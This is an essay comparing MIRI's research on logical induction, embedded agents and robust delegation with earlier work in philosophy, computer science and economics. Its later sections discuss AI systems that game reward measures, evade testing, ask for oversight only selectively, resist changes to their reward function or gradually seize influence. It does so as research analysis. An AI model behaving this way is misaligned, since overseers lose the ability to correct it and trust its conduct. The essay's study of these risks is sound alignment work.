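An agent that bets on what it will later prove needs probabilities for mathematical statements that it hasn't settled yet. Ordinary probability theory leaves no room for them. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, show why with the 87,653rd decimal digit of π:

1. Suppose that the digit is in fact a 7. This is a mathematical truth, so every statement implies it, including "1 + 1 = 2".
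2. If A implies B, the laws of probability don't allow B to be less probable than A.
3. Anyone who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must therefore be certain that the digit is a 7, without having calculated it.

Logicians and philosophers had worked on this difficulty with mathematical statements since 1950. Economists and computer scientists had meanwhile studied how limited reasoners can make the best use of a given amount of thinking. MIRI's researchers built on the work about mathematical statements but made little use of the work about thinking time.

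### Probabilities for mathematical statements

I. J. Good, a British statistician, pointed out the problem in a 1950 book. He thought that probabilities should change as a person thinks, even if no new evidence arrives, and later called such probabilities "evolving" or "dynamic". In chess, one of his examples, everything that determines the outcome under perfect play is visible on the board, but a player's estimate of the chances changes with each line of play they analyse. Good proposed a weaker kind of consistency for people with limited time, but no general rule for what the probabilities should be.

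Jerzy Łoś and Haim Gaifman worked on something more abstract. The standard axioms give probabilities to sets of outcomes, whereas Łoś in 1955 gave them to sentences. In 1964 Gaifman worked out what consistency then requires:

- A provable sentence has probability 1.
- A refutable sentence has probability 0.
- If A and B can't both be true, the probability of "A or B" is the sum of their probabilities.

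An assignment that meets these conditions amounts to a probability distribution over all the complete and consistent ways things could be. Gaifman also wanted the reasoner to become certain of a generalisation, such as "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes", as it gets closer to having checked every instance. These conditions are for a reasoner with unlimited time, because they require certainty about every theorem from the start.

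Ian Hacking was more interested in actual people. *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (Hacking 2012, first published in 1967) starts from a complaint by the statistician Leonard Savage. According to the theory of personal probability, someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π should calculate the digit, even if this costs more than the bet could win. Hacking's remedy was to require people to rule out only what they know to be false, instead of everything that is logically impossible. Someone can know p, and know that p implies q, without having inferred q. Until they do, Hacking allows them to be less confident of q than of p.

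This also changes the main argument for the laws of probability. A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money however things turn out, and Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti had argued that people who violate the laws will accept one. But a bookmaker who knows more mathematics than a customer can always construct a Dutch book against them, so by this argument, anyone who isn't logically omniscient is irrational. Hacking wanted a weaker test, in which a sure loss counts against people only if they knew enough to foresee it.

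In his 2004 paper on limited reasoners, Gaifman required consistency only within the limited collection of sentences the reasoner is working with, and he sketched a way to assign probabilities to arithmetic statements.

MIRI's 2014 agenda drew on Łoś and Gaifman but not on Hacking. In it, Soares and Fallenstein adopt the idea of a distribution over complete theories. A limited reasoner can't have such a distribution, but it could treat an assignment of true and false to sentences as possible until it finds a contradiction. Soares and Fallenstein then ask what distribution the reasoner should start from. They also cite Good, though for his 1965 suggestion that self-improving machines could bring about an "intelligence explosion".

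### How logical induction works

In 2016 MIRI's researchers published a method they called logical induction. They describe the reasoner as a market in mathematical statements:

1. A slow process publishes theorems. By day n it might have published every theorem of arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters.
2. Each day the reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for every statement. A share pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%. The reasoner has to buy and sell at these prices.
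3. Traders look at the prices and place orders. A trader is any program that works out its order for day n in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n.
4. The value of a trader's shares depends on statements that may still be unsettled. The trader therefore has a range of possible net worths, one for each way of making statements true or false that fits the theorems published so far.
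5. A trader exploits the market if, over all the days, these net worths have a lower limit but no upper limit. In other words, it can make unlimited profits while risking a limited sum.
6. The reasoner is a "logical inductor" if no trader exploits its market.

A sale counts as buying a negative number of shares, so the net worth in step 4 is:

```
net worth on day n  =  sum over all trades up to day n of
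                       shares bought × (value of one share − price paid)
```

The digits of π show how this forces a reasoner towards sensible probabilities. Take a series of statements that particular digits, each far more remote than the last, are 7s. Suppose no quick method predicts these digits, so one in ten of the statements is true in any selection that a trader could make. Suppose also that the reasoner keeps pricing new statements at 30 cents. A trader can sell one share, wait until the statement is settled, and then sell a share in a newer one:

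- Nine times out of ten the digit is not a 7, and the trader keeps the 30 cents.
- One time in ten it is a 7. The trader pays out $1 and so loses 70 cents.
- The average gain per sale is 0.9 × $0.30 − 0.1 × $0.70 = $0.20.

The trader never has more than one unsettled share, and it can lose only a limited amount in a run of 7s before the average gain makes up for it. Over infinitely many sales, its profit grows without limit. If the reasoner's price were 5 cents, a trader could profit by buying, gaining 0.1 × $0.95 − 0.9 × $0.05 = $0.05 per share on average. A logical inductor's prices for these statements must therefore approach 10 cents.

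Statements about the market itself are harder to price. One example is "this statement is true if and only if its price is below 50 cents". At 40 cents it is true, so traders should buy it, and at 60 cents it is false, so they should sell. If a trader switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, there would be no price at which it did neither. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this by requiring each trader's orders to change continuously with the prices, so a trader that buys at 40 cents and sells at 60 must do nothing at some price in between.

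The same requirement makes it possible to construct a logical inductor. For any single trader, there are prices at which it would not trade. The algorithm combines the orders of many traders into those of one "supertrader", adding more traders each day, and looks for prices at which the supertrader would not trade.

Many other good properties follow, usually because a trader could exploit any market that lacked them. For example, the price of a statement can't swing between 40 and 60 cents forever, because a trader could keep buying low and selling high. A logical inductor also learns to anticipate proofs. If a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, the inductor eventually becomes confident that the next run will too, long before that run finishes. This holds even if no general proof of the pattern exists and each run takes much longer than the one before. The paper compares this to the mathematician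 G. H. Hardy proving enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's conjectures that he learned to trust the rest before anyone could prove them.

All of this concerns the long run, because the theorems put no limit on how long the reasoner may take to notice a pattern. A logical inductor is still a logical inductor if someone changes its prices on any finite number of days, so it could be badly wrong about the 87,653rd digit of π until the day the digit is calculated. MIRI's announcement of the result, *New paper* (2016), describes the algorithm as computable but inefficient, and the paper itself describes it as impractical.

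### What logical induction owed to earlier work

The 2016 paper draws on much older work than the 2014 agenda does. It lists 17 requirements for reasoning about mathematics with limited time, and traces most of them to earlier authors. Logical induction was designed to meet only two of these: that a program can compute the beliefs, and that nobody can make a Dutch book against them in practice. The paper then proves that it meets ten more. The table shows a selection.

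| Requirement | Earlier source named in the paper | Does a logical inductor meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| A program can compute the beliefs | Good (1950) | Yes |
| The beliefs become consistent in the limit | Gaifman (1964) | Yes |
| Unpredictable statements get the probability that matches how often similar ones are true | Savage (1967) | Yes, in the long run |
| The reasoner knows its own beliefs | Hintikka (1962) | Yes, in the long run |
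| Nobody can make a Dutch book in practice | Hacking (1967), Eells (1990) | Yes, against traders limited to polynomial time |
| Belief in a true generalisation approaches certainty as the instances checked approach all of them | Gaifman (1964) | No |
| Thinking time goes to the questions that matter for a decision | Savage (1967) | No |

MIRI's researchers had already argued against Ellery Eells's defence of evidential decision theory, and they later credited him with a clear discussion of logical omniscience and of flaws in Hacking's solution.

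Gaifman's condition on generalisations, which comes from the older literature, is a natural requirement to place on beliefs. But much later, in 2013, Will Sawin and Abram Demski, one of them at MIRI, proved that no computable procedure can approach beliefs that satisfy it along with some other modest requirements.

The idea of weakening the Dutch book argument came from philosophy, and the 2016 paper calls it the cornerstone of its framework. Several other parts of the framework came from computer science. Alina Beygelzimer, John Langford and David Pennock used betting markets to build a learning algorithm in 2012. Scott Aaronson argued in 2013 that philosophers need the theory of computing time to understand logical omniscience. The 2016 paper's algorithm pools many traders in a way that resembles Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction, which also lies behind AIXI.

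*Logical Induction* added a single precise criterion based on these ideas and a proof that an algorithm satisfies it. Under Hacking's theory, a person can be reasonable without knowing a digit of π, but the theory doesn't determine how probable they should consider a particular value, such as 7, before they work it out. Either 10% or 30% would be acceptable. Under logical induction, a reasoner that keeps answering 30% for digit after digit eventually loses unlimited amounts of money to a fairly simple trader.

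This case gives some support to the claim that earlier reading would have produced the same answers sooner. In 2014 MIRI was looking for a good starting distribution, in the tradition of Gaifman. The successful method started instead from the question of who can win money from the reasoner, which Hacking had raised in 1967. A researcher who knew Hacking's paper in 2012 would have had a reason to try this approach earlier. That would have saved a few years at most, since the answer came out less than two years after the agenda.

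But the researchers might not have got far with Hacking's idea alone. It had been in print for 49 years, and apparently nobody had turned it into an algorithm of this kind. MIRI's researchers had also made partial attempts first, including the paper on learning with delays. They credit Dutch book arguments as a key inspiration but describe Hacking's approach only as similar in spirit to theirs. They may have found the criterion through reading Hacking, or recognised it in his work only later, while writing up the history.

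The exchange eventually went both ways. In 2017, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues presented a short version of their work, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, at a conference on rationality and knowledge that logicians, economists and philosophers attend. The title uses the philosophers' name for the problem instead of MIRI's.

### Choosing the best program for a machine

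Savage's complaint was partly about the effort thinking takes, which logical induction doesn't address. A logical inductor doesn't select which questions to work on, so it may use computing time on statements that don't affect its decisions.

In the 1950s, the economist and political scientist Herbert Simon made the time and effort that thinking takes central to his account of human choice. Someone selling a house decides on an acceptable price and takes the first offer that meets it, rather than working out the probability of every possible offer. They may lower that price if no offer meets it. Simon called this "satisficing".

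Good had a more ambitious standard. His "type I" rationality is the usual advice to maximise expected utility, and "type II" rationality is the same advice with the time and effort of thinking taken into account. For instance, a chess player with two minutes left may do better to play a decent move at once than to find the best one and lose on time. The drawback is that working out how long to think also takes time and effort, which must be taken into account in turn, and so on without end.

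The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian got around this in 1995 by comparing whole programs. They contrasted the perfectly rational agent with the bounded-optimal one:

```
Perfect rationality:  choose the behaviour f with the highest  V(f, E, U)
Bounded optimality:   choose the program l with the highest    V(Agent(l, M), E, U)
```

V is the expected value, under a utility function U, of what happens in an environment E. Perfect rationality allows any behaviour, including behaviour that no computer could produce. Bounded optimality allows only programs that a particular machine M can run, and Agent(l, M) is the behaviour produced when M runs the program l. Bounded optimality needs no separate penalty for computation time, because a program that runs for too long gets worse results.

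One of their examples is a machine that reads the addresses on letters and sends each letter to a bin. Suppose each letter has to leave within three seconds. One program takes one second and is right 80% of the time, while another takes four seconds and is right 95% of the time. The quick program is better on this machine because the slow one misses the deadline. On a machine twice as fast, the slow program takes two seconds and becomes the better choice.

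As the example suggests, small changes in hardware can alter which program is best, and finding the best one is usually infeasible. Russell and Subramanian therefore added a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets this standard if, on a machine faster by some fixed factor, it does at least as well as any rival does on the original machine. The comparison only has to hold in sufficiently complex environments. They showed how to construct such programs for versions of the letter-sorting task.

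### Why MIRI took the other route

MIRI's researchers knew this tradition by 2016. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their subject as closely related to bounded rationality and cite Simon and several works by Russell. Ignorance therefore doesn't explain why the agenda went another way. The rule of choosing uncrowded problems may have contributed.

MIRI's researchers first wanted to describe good reasoning for an agent like Emmy, even if the description ignored practical limits on speed and memory. Engineers could approximate it later. Russell and Subramanian instead include those limits from the start and look for the program that does best under them.

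MIRI defends the order of its work by saying that it wanted understanding, not something to run. Soares and Fallenstein say that understanding a system requires knowing exactly what problem it is supposed to solve and why this particular system can be expected to solve it. People can start on the first part before such systems exist, but not on the second. Demski and Garrabrant add that AIXI makes them feel they understand how an agent like Alexei works, and they want to understand Emmy in the same way.

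This is a good reason to study something impractical, but not to prefer MIRI's route to Russell and Subramanian's. Bounded optimality is also a definition, and nobody proposes to run a search through every program that fits on a computer. It even has roughly the form that Soares and Fallenstein asked for in the agenda. They wanted a measure of how well an agent would do if someone built it in the real world, and they gave Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's measure of intelligence as an example of the right kind of answer. Russell and Subramanian's V is such a measure, and unlike Legg and Hutter's, it takes the agent's hardware into account.

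It also handles the five-and-ten problem, much as the open reading of "my decision algorithm" does, because the designer compares two programs that could both run.

But the formula assumes a given environment and a machine in a known place with known inputs and outputs, so the agent is still dualistic despite its limited computing power. Bounded optimality doesn't answer Soares and Fallenstein's question of which environments contain a given agent and how probable each one is. It also relies on a designer outside the world to choose the agent's program. An agent that has to choose its own successor or next action still faces the original difficulty.

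MIRI also argued that the definition identifies the program that scores best without explaining why it does, which is a better argument than the one about understanding in general. Soares and Fallenstein describe an experiment, published by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell in 2002, in which an evolutionary search had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The search found a circuit that used the tracks on the circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. That circuit would presumably have failed in a room without computers. The example also undermines the neat division between machine and environment, because the circuit depended on things that nobody had thought of as part of it.

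Searching for whatever works may be dangerous as well as uninformative. According to Demski and Garrabrant, collecting things one doesn't understand and checking whether they achieve a goal is the method most likely to produce subsystems that work against that goal. Someone who shares this worry can accept bounded optimality as a standard and still want a theory of why the best program reasons as it does.

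In 2012, before MIRI published its agenda, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring combined bounded optimality with Legg and Hutter's measure. They defined the best starting program below a certain length for an agent whose environment carries out all its computation and can alter the agent. This comes much closer to Emmy's situation than Russell and Subramanian's letter sorter does, but their definition doesn't describe how the best program should reason about a theorem it hasn't proved. Bounded optimality could therefore have given the agenda a good definition of success, but not a replacement for logical induction.

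### An agent made of cells

*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) starts from the limits on an agent's computing power. It studies continual learning, in which a system keeps learning for as long as it runs. The "big world hypothesis" is that the world is too large for an agent ever to learn a final, perfect way of behaving, so it should keep adapting.

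Other researchers had represented an agent's limits by capping its memory, computing power or energy. Lewandowski and colleagues consider such caps arbitrary and point out that a cap prevents anyone from improving the agent by making it bigger. They wanted the limit to follow from the agent's place in the world. They cite Demski and Garrabrant for the point that agents are part of their environment, a fact researchers normally leave out of the problem.

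Their illustration is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells. Each cell's next colour depends only on its present colour and those of its eight neighbours. Despite this simple rule, the grid can carry out any computation, so a finite patch of cells can act as an agent. Some cells in the patch hold its inputs, some its outputs and some its internal state, and all follow the same rule as the rest of the grid. However large the patch is, it has a finite number of states and the grid around it doesn't, so there are always patterns of behaviour the patch can't produce.

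Lewandowski and colleagues prove that such a patch is equivalent to an ordinary agent with a partial view of its environment if, over some number of steps, the outside affects its internal cells only through its input cells. So an agent inside a world like Emmy's can, as a special case, be as cleanly separated from its environment as Alexei is from his game. But the proof assumes well-defined inputs, which Demski and Garrabrant say an embedded agent lacks.

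The agent's goal is also unusual. It tries to maximise "interactivity":

```
interactivity  =  K(future behaviour)  −  K(future behaviour, given past behaviour)
```

Lewandowski and colleagues propose interactivity as a measure of an agent's ability to keep adapting, though they acknowledge that the proposal is speculative. Interactivity measures how much an agent's past shortens the description of its future behaviour, where description length, K, is the length of the shortest program that produces a sequence. An agent that repeats one action forever scores close to zero because its future already has a very short description. An agent that acts at random also scores close to zero because its past doesn't help describe its future. A high score requires behaviour that is complicated but predictable from what came before, and the highest score an agent can reach depends on its capacity.

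No program can compute K in general, so their experiments use prediction errors instead. The score is how much lower the errors are when a predictor continues learning than when it stops. They prove that an agent pursuing this score does worse if it stops learning. This is not very surprising, because a predictor that has stopped learning scores zero by definition. The proof doesn't show that an agent with some other goal, such as winning at chess, would always need to keep learning.

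In the experiment, the agent observes only its own actions. It has to choose actions that a frozen predictor would get wrong and a learning predictor would get right. Lewandowski and colleagues compared two kinds of neural network for choosing these actions. In a deep linear network, each layer only multiplies and adds, apart from a final step that keeps the output within range. It produced a slowly changing wave and sustained its score. The other kind used ReLU, a standard operation that sets negative numbers to zero, and its score collapsed. Adding layers to the linear network raised its score a lot, while widening them helped slightly. The predictor was linear in both cases, which may have favoured the linear network.

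This work gives a precise model of an agent that is smaller than its world and made of the same stuff, and a test that people can run on existing networks. But the agent scores well by staying slightly ahead of its own predictions, so the experiment doesn't measure how well it would reason about an unproved theorem or an action it won't take.

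## Testing the claim on delegation and flawed measures

Demski and Garrabrant describe robust delegation as an odd kind of principal-agent problem. The principal has all the power in one sense, because it builds the agent and decides exactly what it will be like, but the agent is much more intelligent, which gives it power of another kind. The agent's job is also hard, and they compare it to helping a toddler whose goals may not make sense and who seems to want almost anything if asked in the right way.

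By 1991 economists had a detailed theory of delegation, which MIRI's main texts don't cite. The theory included an exact account of how a flawed measure misdirects the person it is meant to motivate.

### What economists knew about delegation

Adam Smith complained in 1776 that company directors can't be expected to watch over other people's money as carefully as partners watch over their own. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström* (2016), the background paper for that year's economics prize, explains how the modern theory treats such cases. The agent chooses how hard to work, but the principal sees only a result that also depends on luck. If the agent doesn't mind risk and has enough money, the principal can sell them the business for a fixed fee. The agent keeps whatever the business earns, so they have every reason to run it well.

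Most people do mind risk, so the contract has to balance incentives against a steady income. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, gives the answer for a simple case in which the agent earns a salary plus a share β of the output:

```
best β  =  1 / (1 + r × σ² × k)
```

Here r is how much the agent dislikes risk, σ² is the variance of the luck, and k is how quickly extra effort becomes more unpleasant. If all three are 1, the agent should get half of any extra output. If the variance is 4 instead, the best share falls to a fifth.

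This model assumes that the principal can measure everything they want from the agent. In 1975, the year of Goodhart's paper, Steven Kerr published "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B", and Gibbons admits that the classic model can't even represent the situation described in that title. One of Gibbons's own examples is the food company Heinz, which gave managers a bonus only if earnings rose from the year before. The managers produced steady growth by shifting shipment dates and paying for services early, at some cost to the company.

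*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) supplied the missing theory. Suppose a homeowner wants a builder to be careful and punctual but can measure only punctuality. A job done without any care is worthless, and the builder is happy to work up to a certain number of hours without extra pay.

1. On a fixed wage, the builder works those hours and will divide them however the homeowner asks. The job gets both care and speed.
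2. With any bonus for punctuality, however small, the builder puts every hour into speed, and the job is worthless.
3. With a penalty for punctuality, the builder puts no time into speed and stops work earlier, which is also worse than the fixed wage.

So the best contract does not tie pay to the measure, even if it is accurate. Holmstrom and Milgrom make the same point about teachers, who may neglect curiosity and creative thinking if they are paid for their pupils' test scores. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest remedies other than pay, such as forbidding activities that compete for the agent's attention, or giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another.

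Field studies support the basic idea. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes an experiment in Chinese factories where per-item bonuses raised output but lowered quality. In another experiment, teachers who were paid for test scores spent more time preparing pupils for tests, but there was little sign that they otherwise taught more or better.

A third body of work, on incomplete contracts, starts from the fact that nobody can write a contract that covers every situation. Oliver Hart, Sanford Grossman and John Moore asked who should make the decisions a contract leaves open. For example, a company can't specify an invention in advance. If it employs the inventor on a salary, the company owns the result, but the inventor gains little from making it good. An independent inventor gains more from quality, but has less reason to tailor the invention to that company.

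### What a flawed measure costs

Gibbons works through a simple version of the multitask model. The agent chooses two kinds of effort, a₁ and a₂. The numbers f₁ and f₂ say how much each is worth to the principal, and g₁ and g₂ say how much each adds to the measure:

```
value to the principal   =  f₁a₁ + f₂a₂
measured performance     =  g₁a₁ + g₂a₂
cost to the agent        =  (a₁² + a₂²) / 2
pay                      =  salary + β × measured performance
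```

Gibbons also includes luck, but here the agent doesn't mind risk, so it makes no difference to the result. The agent increases each kind of effort until a little more would cost as much as it earns, which gives a₁ = βg₁ and a₂ = βg₂. The surplus is the value minus the cost of the effort, since pay only moves money from one person to the other. It is highest when

```
β  =  (f₁g₁ + f₂g₂) / (g₁² + g₂²)
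```

Let a₁ be a teacher's effort on basic skills and a₂ the effort on curiosity. They are equally valuable, so f = (1, 1), but the test measures only basic skills, so g = (1, 0). The formula gives β = 1. The table shows the results at that rate and at others.

| β | Effort on basic skills | Effort on curiosity | Value | Cost | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
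| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 4.5 | −1.5 |

A teacher who put 1 unit into each would produce a value of 2 at a cost of 1, for a surplus of 1. Even the best bonus rate on the flawed test therefore achieves only half of the possible surplus. In general, if f and g are drawn as arrows with an angle θ between them, the best contract achieves cos²θ of the ideal surplus. Here θ is 45°, which gives one half.

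The teacher in this version neglects curiosity but does no harm. Mechanics at Sears auto-repair shops harmed their customers. They earned commission on the repairs that customers authorised, and talked customers into unnecessary work until California officials prepared to close the business. Sears abolished the scheme in 1992. Let a₁ be effort on finding real faults and a₂ effort on inventing false ones, with f = (1, −1) and g = (1, 1). The best β is now 0. At β = 1, a mechanic does 1 unit of each, the good and the harm cancel out, and the surplus is −1.

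The model also shows that correlation with the goal isn't enough to make a good performance measure. A good measure leads to valuable actions when someone pays for it. A division's earnings and the company's share price may rise and fall together because both follow the business cycle, but paying managers for earnings would still lead them to neglect the long term. Gibbons credits this point to George Baker. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes any performance measure by how far it distorts the agent's choices and how much risk it brings.

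### The four kinds of Goodhart failure

MIRI's researchers approached the subject through Goodhart's law. Garrabrant first proposed that it covers at least four mechanisms, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, gave each a simple model:

- In a regressional failure, the measure is the goal plus noise, and choosing the highest score also selects for lucky noise. A basketball team that picks players by height alone will get good players, but not as good as their height suggests. If the goal and the noise vary equally and follow bell curves, an option that scores 4 above average is really only 2 above average, as a rule.
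- In an extremal failure, optimisation leads to conditions where the usual relationship no longer holds. An instrument may read too low in winds above its design limit, so its readings stop indicating how much damage to expect.
- In a causal failure, acting on the measure breaks its link with the goal. Carrying an umbrella doesn't make it rain.
- In an adversarial failure, someone with other goals exploits the measure. British officials in colonial India supposedly paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money.

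Demski and Garrabrant say that as optimisation gets stronger, these failures tend to appear in this order: regressional, causal, extremal and then adversarial. So someone who has fixed the early ones may still face the later ones. Adversarial failures are especially hard to predict, because an adversary has reason to wait until testing is over.

The regressional kind is the easiest to treat. In their example, the true value of an option is normally within a few points of 0, and the measure adds or subtracts 10 at random. An option that scores 10.5 is almost certainly worth 0.5, and one that scores −8 is almost certainly worth 2. Someone who knows how the noise works will pick the option with the lower score. But an agent needs a correct model of the noise to do this, and an agent smaller than its world may not have one.

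*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that "adversarial" is too broad a category to be very useful and that the regressional category doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. Both objections are reasonable. On the second, Goodhart wrote about regularities that collapse when someone uses them for control, whereas a noisy score misleads in the same way whether or not anyone reacts to it.

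Knowing which of the four kinds a failure is also isn't enough to predict how bad it will be. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak law, under which over-optimising the measure is useless, from a strong law, under which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on how often the gap between measure and goal is extremely large. Even if very large gaps are rare, they may be frequent enough that optimising the measure makes things worse.

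### Quantilizers

In 2015, Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer as a partial defence against extremal failures. It starts from a trusted way of choosing actions at random, for which the measure overstates the true value by at most c on average. It keeps the top-scoring fraction q of those actions and picks one of them at random, so its expected overestimate is at most c/q.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely plans, and the measure overstates their value by $1 on average, or $1,000 in total. A quantilizer with f = 1% chooses among the ten plans with the highest scores. In the worst case, all $1,000 of error is in those ten, so the expected overestimate is $100, which is $1 divided by 0.01. An agent that always takes the top plan could be wrong by the full $1,000. Someone willing to accept an expected error of $20 would set f to 5% and choose among the top 50.

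Quantilizing is attractive because it doesn't require knowing which plans are bad, but the bound still depends on knowing c, and one disastrous plan can change c a great deal. If a single plan among the thousand has a hidden cost of $1 million, c is at least $1,000 and the bound at 1% is at least $100,000. Demski and Garrabrant also ask where the trusted distribution comes from. They worry that people will keep lowering f because performance seems to improve, until something suddenly goes wrong. A quantilizer that builds a successor also has no particular reason to make it a quantilizer.

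Holmstrom and Milgrom had shown 24 years before Taylor's proposal that weak incentives can be better than strong ones. The two ideas work differently. A low bonus rate reduces an agent's effort, but if the agent discovers an easy way to get an enormous score, even a small bonus may make it worthwhile. A quantilizer would probably not choose that action, because it picks at random from many. Calculating the economists' bonus rate, β, also requires knowing what each kind of effort is worth, while the quantilizer's bound requires only an average error. Reading the economists could have suggested optimising less, but not the quantilizer's way of doing so.

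### Which failures the economic model captures

The multitask model covers adversarial failures best, at least where the principal pays the agent. Manheim and Garrabrant describe the cobra case by adding the regulator's measure to the agent's original goal. The objective of Gibbons's agent has the same form when β is 1, because the agent originally wants to avoid effort and the contract adds measured performance. The model also covers those causal failures in which someone raises the measure without helping the goal, as when a teacher changes pupils' marks.

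The economic theory of delegation mostly doesn't cover regressional failures. Its classic model includes noise, but noise matters in it because the agent dislikes uncertain income. A regressional failure happens because someone chooses the option with the best of many noisy scores. Demski and Garrabrant cite the right older work on this, the management science paper on disappointing choices.

Extremal failures are missing from Gibbons's model because its equations are linear. The thousandth unit of effort on basic skills adds as much to the value and to the score as the first. An economist could easily use nonlinear equations instead, but a principal who knew those equations would choose β to avoid the range where extremal failures occur.

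The most important limitation of the model in all these cases is that the principal knows every action the agent can take and what each is worth. Suppose the owner of the repair shops never thought of invented faults. The owner would then know only about a₁, with f₁ = g₁ = 1, and would calculate that the best β is 1 and the expected surplus is 0.5. The actual surplus would be −1. If the overlooked action did 100 units of harm per unit of effort, the actual surplus would be −100, but the owner would still expect 0.5. A more intelligent agent is likely to find more actions the principal has overlooked.

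### Rewards as incomplete contracts

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) was the first of two direct attempts to apply this economics to AI. Demski and Garrabrant cite earlier work on learning a person's goals by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist. His coauthor, Gillian Hadfield, is an economist and law professor. They compare a contract to a reward function, the rule used to score outcomes for an AI system. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to keep circling the targets without finishing the race.

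"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" argues that mistakes in specifying rewards are routine and largely unavoidable, for much the same reasons that contracts have gaps. People can't think of everything, and spelling out more cases takes time and money. Engineers can't implement rewards for things that no known method can learn, just as courts can't enforce terms about things nobody can verify. People also leave some gaps deliberately because they expect to know more later. The paper therefore recommends that designers look for the best incomplete reward, as economists look for the best incomplete contract.

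Several of their suggestions follow from this:

- A designer of self-driving cars might reward speed less than they could, because courtesy to other drivers is much harder to reward. This is the multitask model again.
- A system that tags photos on a social network could also get rewards for the network's overall health, such as its growth and advertising revenue. This is the equivalent of selling the business to the agent.
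- An AI's willingness to ask for human input might show how closely its goals match ours, since being overruled costs a badly aligned system more. But it could cheat by asking only about decisions where it expects to agree with people.
- If a powerful system resists a change to its reward function, its designers may have to "buy it out". They should choose the original reward with that in mind.

The last two concern corrigibility, one of MIRI's own topics, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss MIRI's 2015 work on it. They call these ideas speculative. Another comes from a model by Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, in which an agent puts less effort into learning about its surroundings if a well-informed principal may overrule it. The principal can therefore sometimes do better by staying uninformed, which would be awkward for people who want to supervise AI closely.

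Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw their main proposal from law. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock over a vase in its path, but a person whose contract mentions only boxes will walk around it, because courts and shared customs add implied terms to the contract. A person who broke the vase might have to pay for it, lose the job or feel ashamed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to alignment will have to draw on similar outside norms. They don't want engineers to write down the norms, since it may be right to break the vase if the boxes contain urgent medical supplies.

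That is a good description of what a helpful successor needs to do, and it adds something to MIRI's problem of learning what the original agent values. But people respect implied terms partly because they fear penalties or feel guilt. A system much more capable than its principal might understand the norms perfectly and have no reason to follow them. The proposal therefore helps more with communicating a goal than with making the agent care about it.

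### Agents more capable than their principals

The second attempt began with a dispute between Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, and the economist Robin Hanson. Christiano had described a future in which AI systems gradually take control from people by pursuing proxies and seeking influence. Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that this fear did not fit the large literature on agency failures. Economists measure such failures partly by "agency rents", roughly what an agent gains beyond what it would need to take the job. Hanson read Christiano as predicting enormous rents.

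Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, checked whether the literature counts against such fears. Christiano told them that the rents in his scenario could be quite ordinary, and that the danger was AI systems later using their growing wealth and influence, perhaps in a conflict with people. Economic models estimate how much an agent can gain but don't cover how it uses those gains.

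They found even less about accidents in which an AI system does something harmful that its designers never considered. They asked the economist Daniel Garrett about a system that is rewarded for reducing carbon dioxide and finds a chemical reaction that does this but also kills everyone. Garrett said this is easy to model, since a principal who doesn't think of the reaction may end up rewarding the system for using it. He thought economists may have given such cases little attention because the conclusion is so immediate, and that nobody should read the literature as evidence that they can't happen.

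Carlier and Davidson also looked for models in which the principal's rationality is more limited than the agent's. After what they describe as an extensive search, including conversations with several contract theorists, they found two papers. Takuro Yamashita, another economist they consulted, explained that economists could model such a principal but mostly hadn't, because of the questions they were asking. Economists tend to study customers who make mistakes when dealing with a sophisticated company, and in those models the company is the principal.

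Results in this field also often depend on small details of the assumptions, so a finding about sales staff may not apply to an AI system. Most models assume that a court will enforce the contract. One commenter thought this was less of a problem than it seemed, since designers delegate to an AI by setting its motivations, which don't need a court to enforce them. Carlier and Davidson concluded that existing models provide little evidence either way, though new ones could help estimate how much AI agents will be able to gain.

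Their search is the best evidence on whether economists had already solved MIRI's problem, but as a curator pointed out below the post, they don't say how they searched, so nobody can repeat it. Another objection in the discussion was that real principals overlook things all the time. Economists would have had good reason to model this if they could not explain many agency problems without it. Hanson added that the burden of argument lies with those who say AI is radically different from the cases in the literature. He also complained that people can dismiss any theory by pointing out that its conclusions depend on its assumptions.

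Hanson is right that a simple model can be useful. The repair-shop calculation is trivial, but it shows exactly what goes wrong when a principal overlooks an action. However, MIRI was asking how to build an agent that won't take such an action, and the calculation can't answer that.

### What reading the economists would have changed

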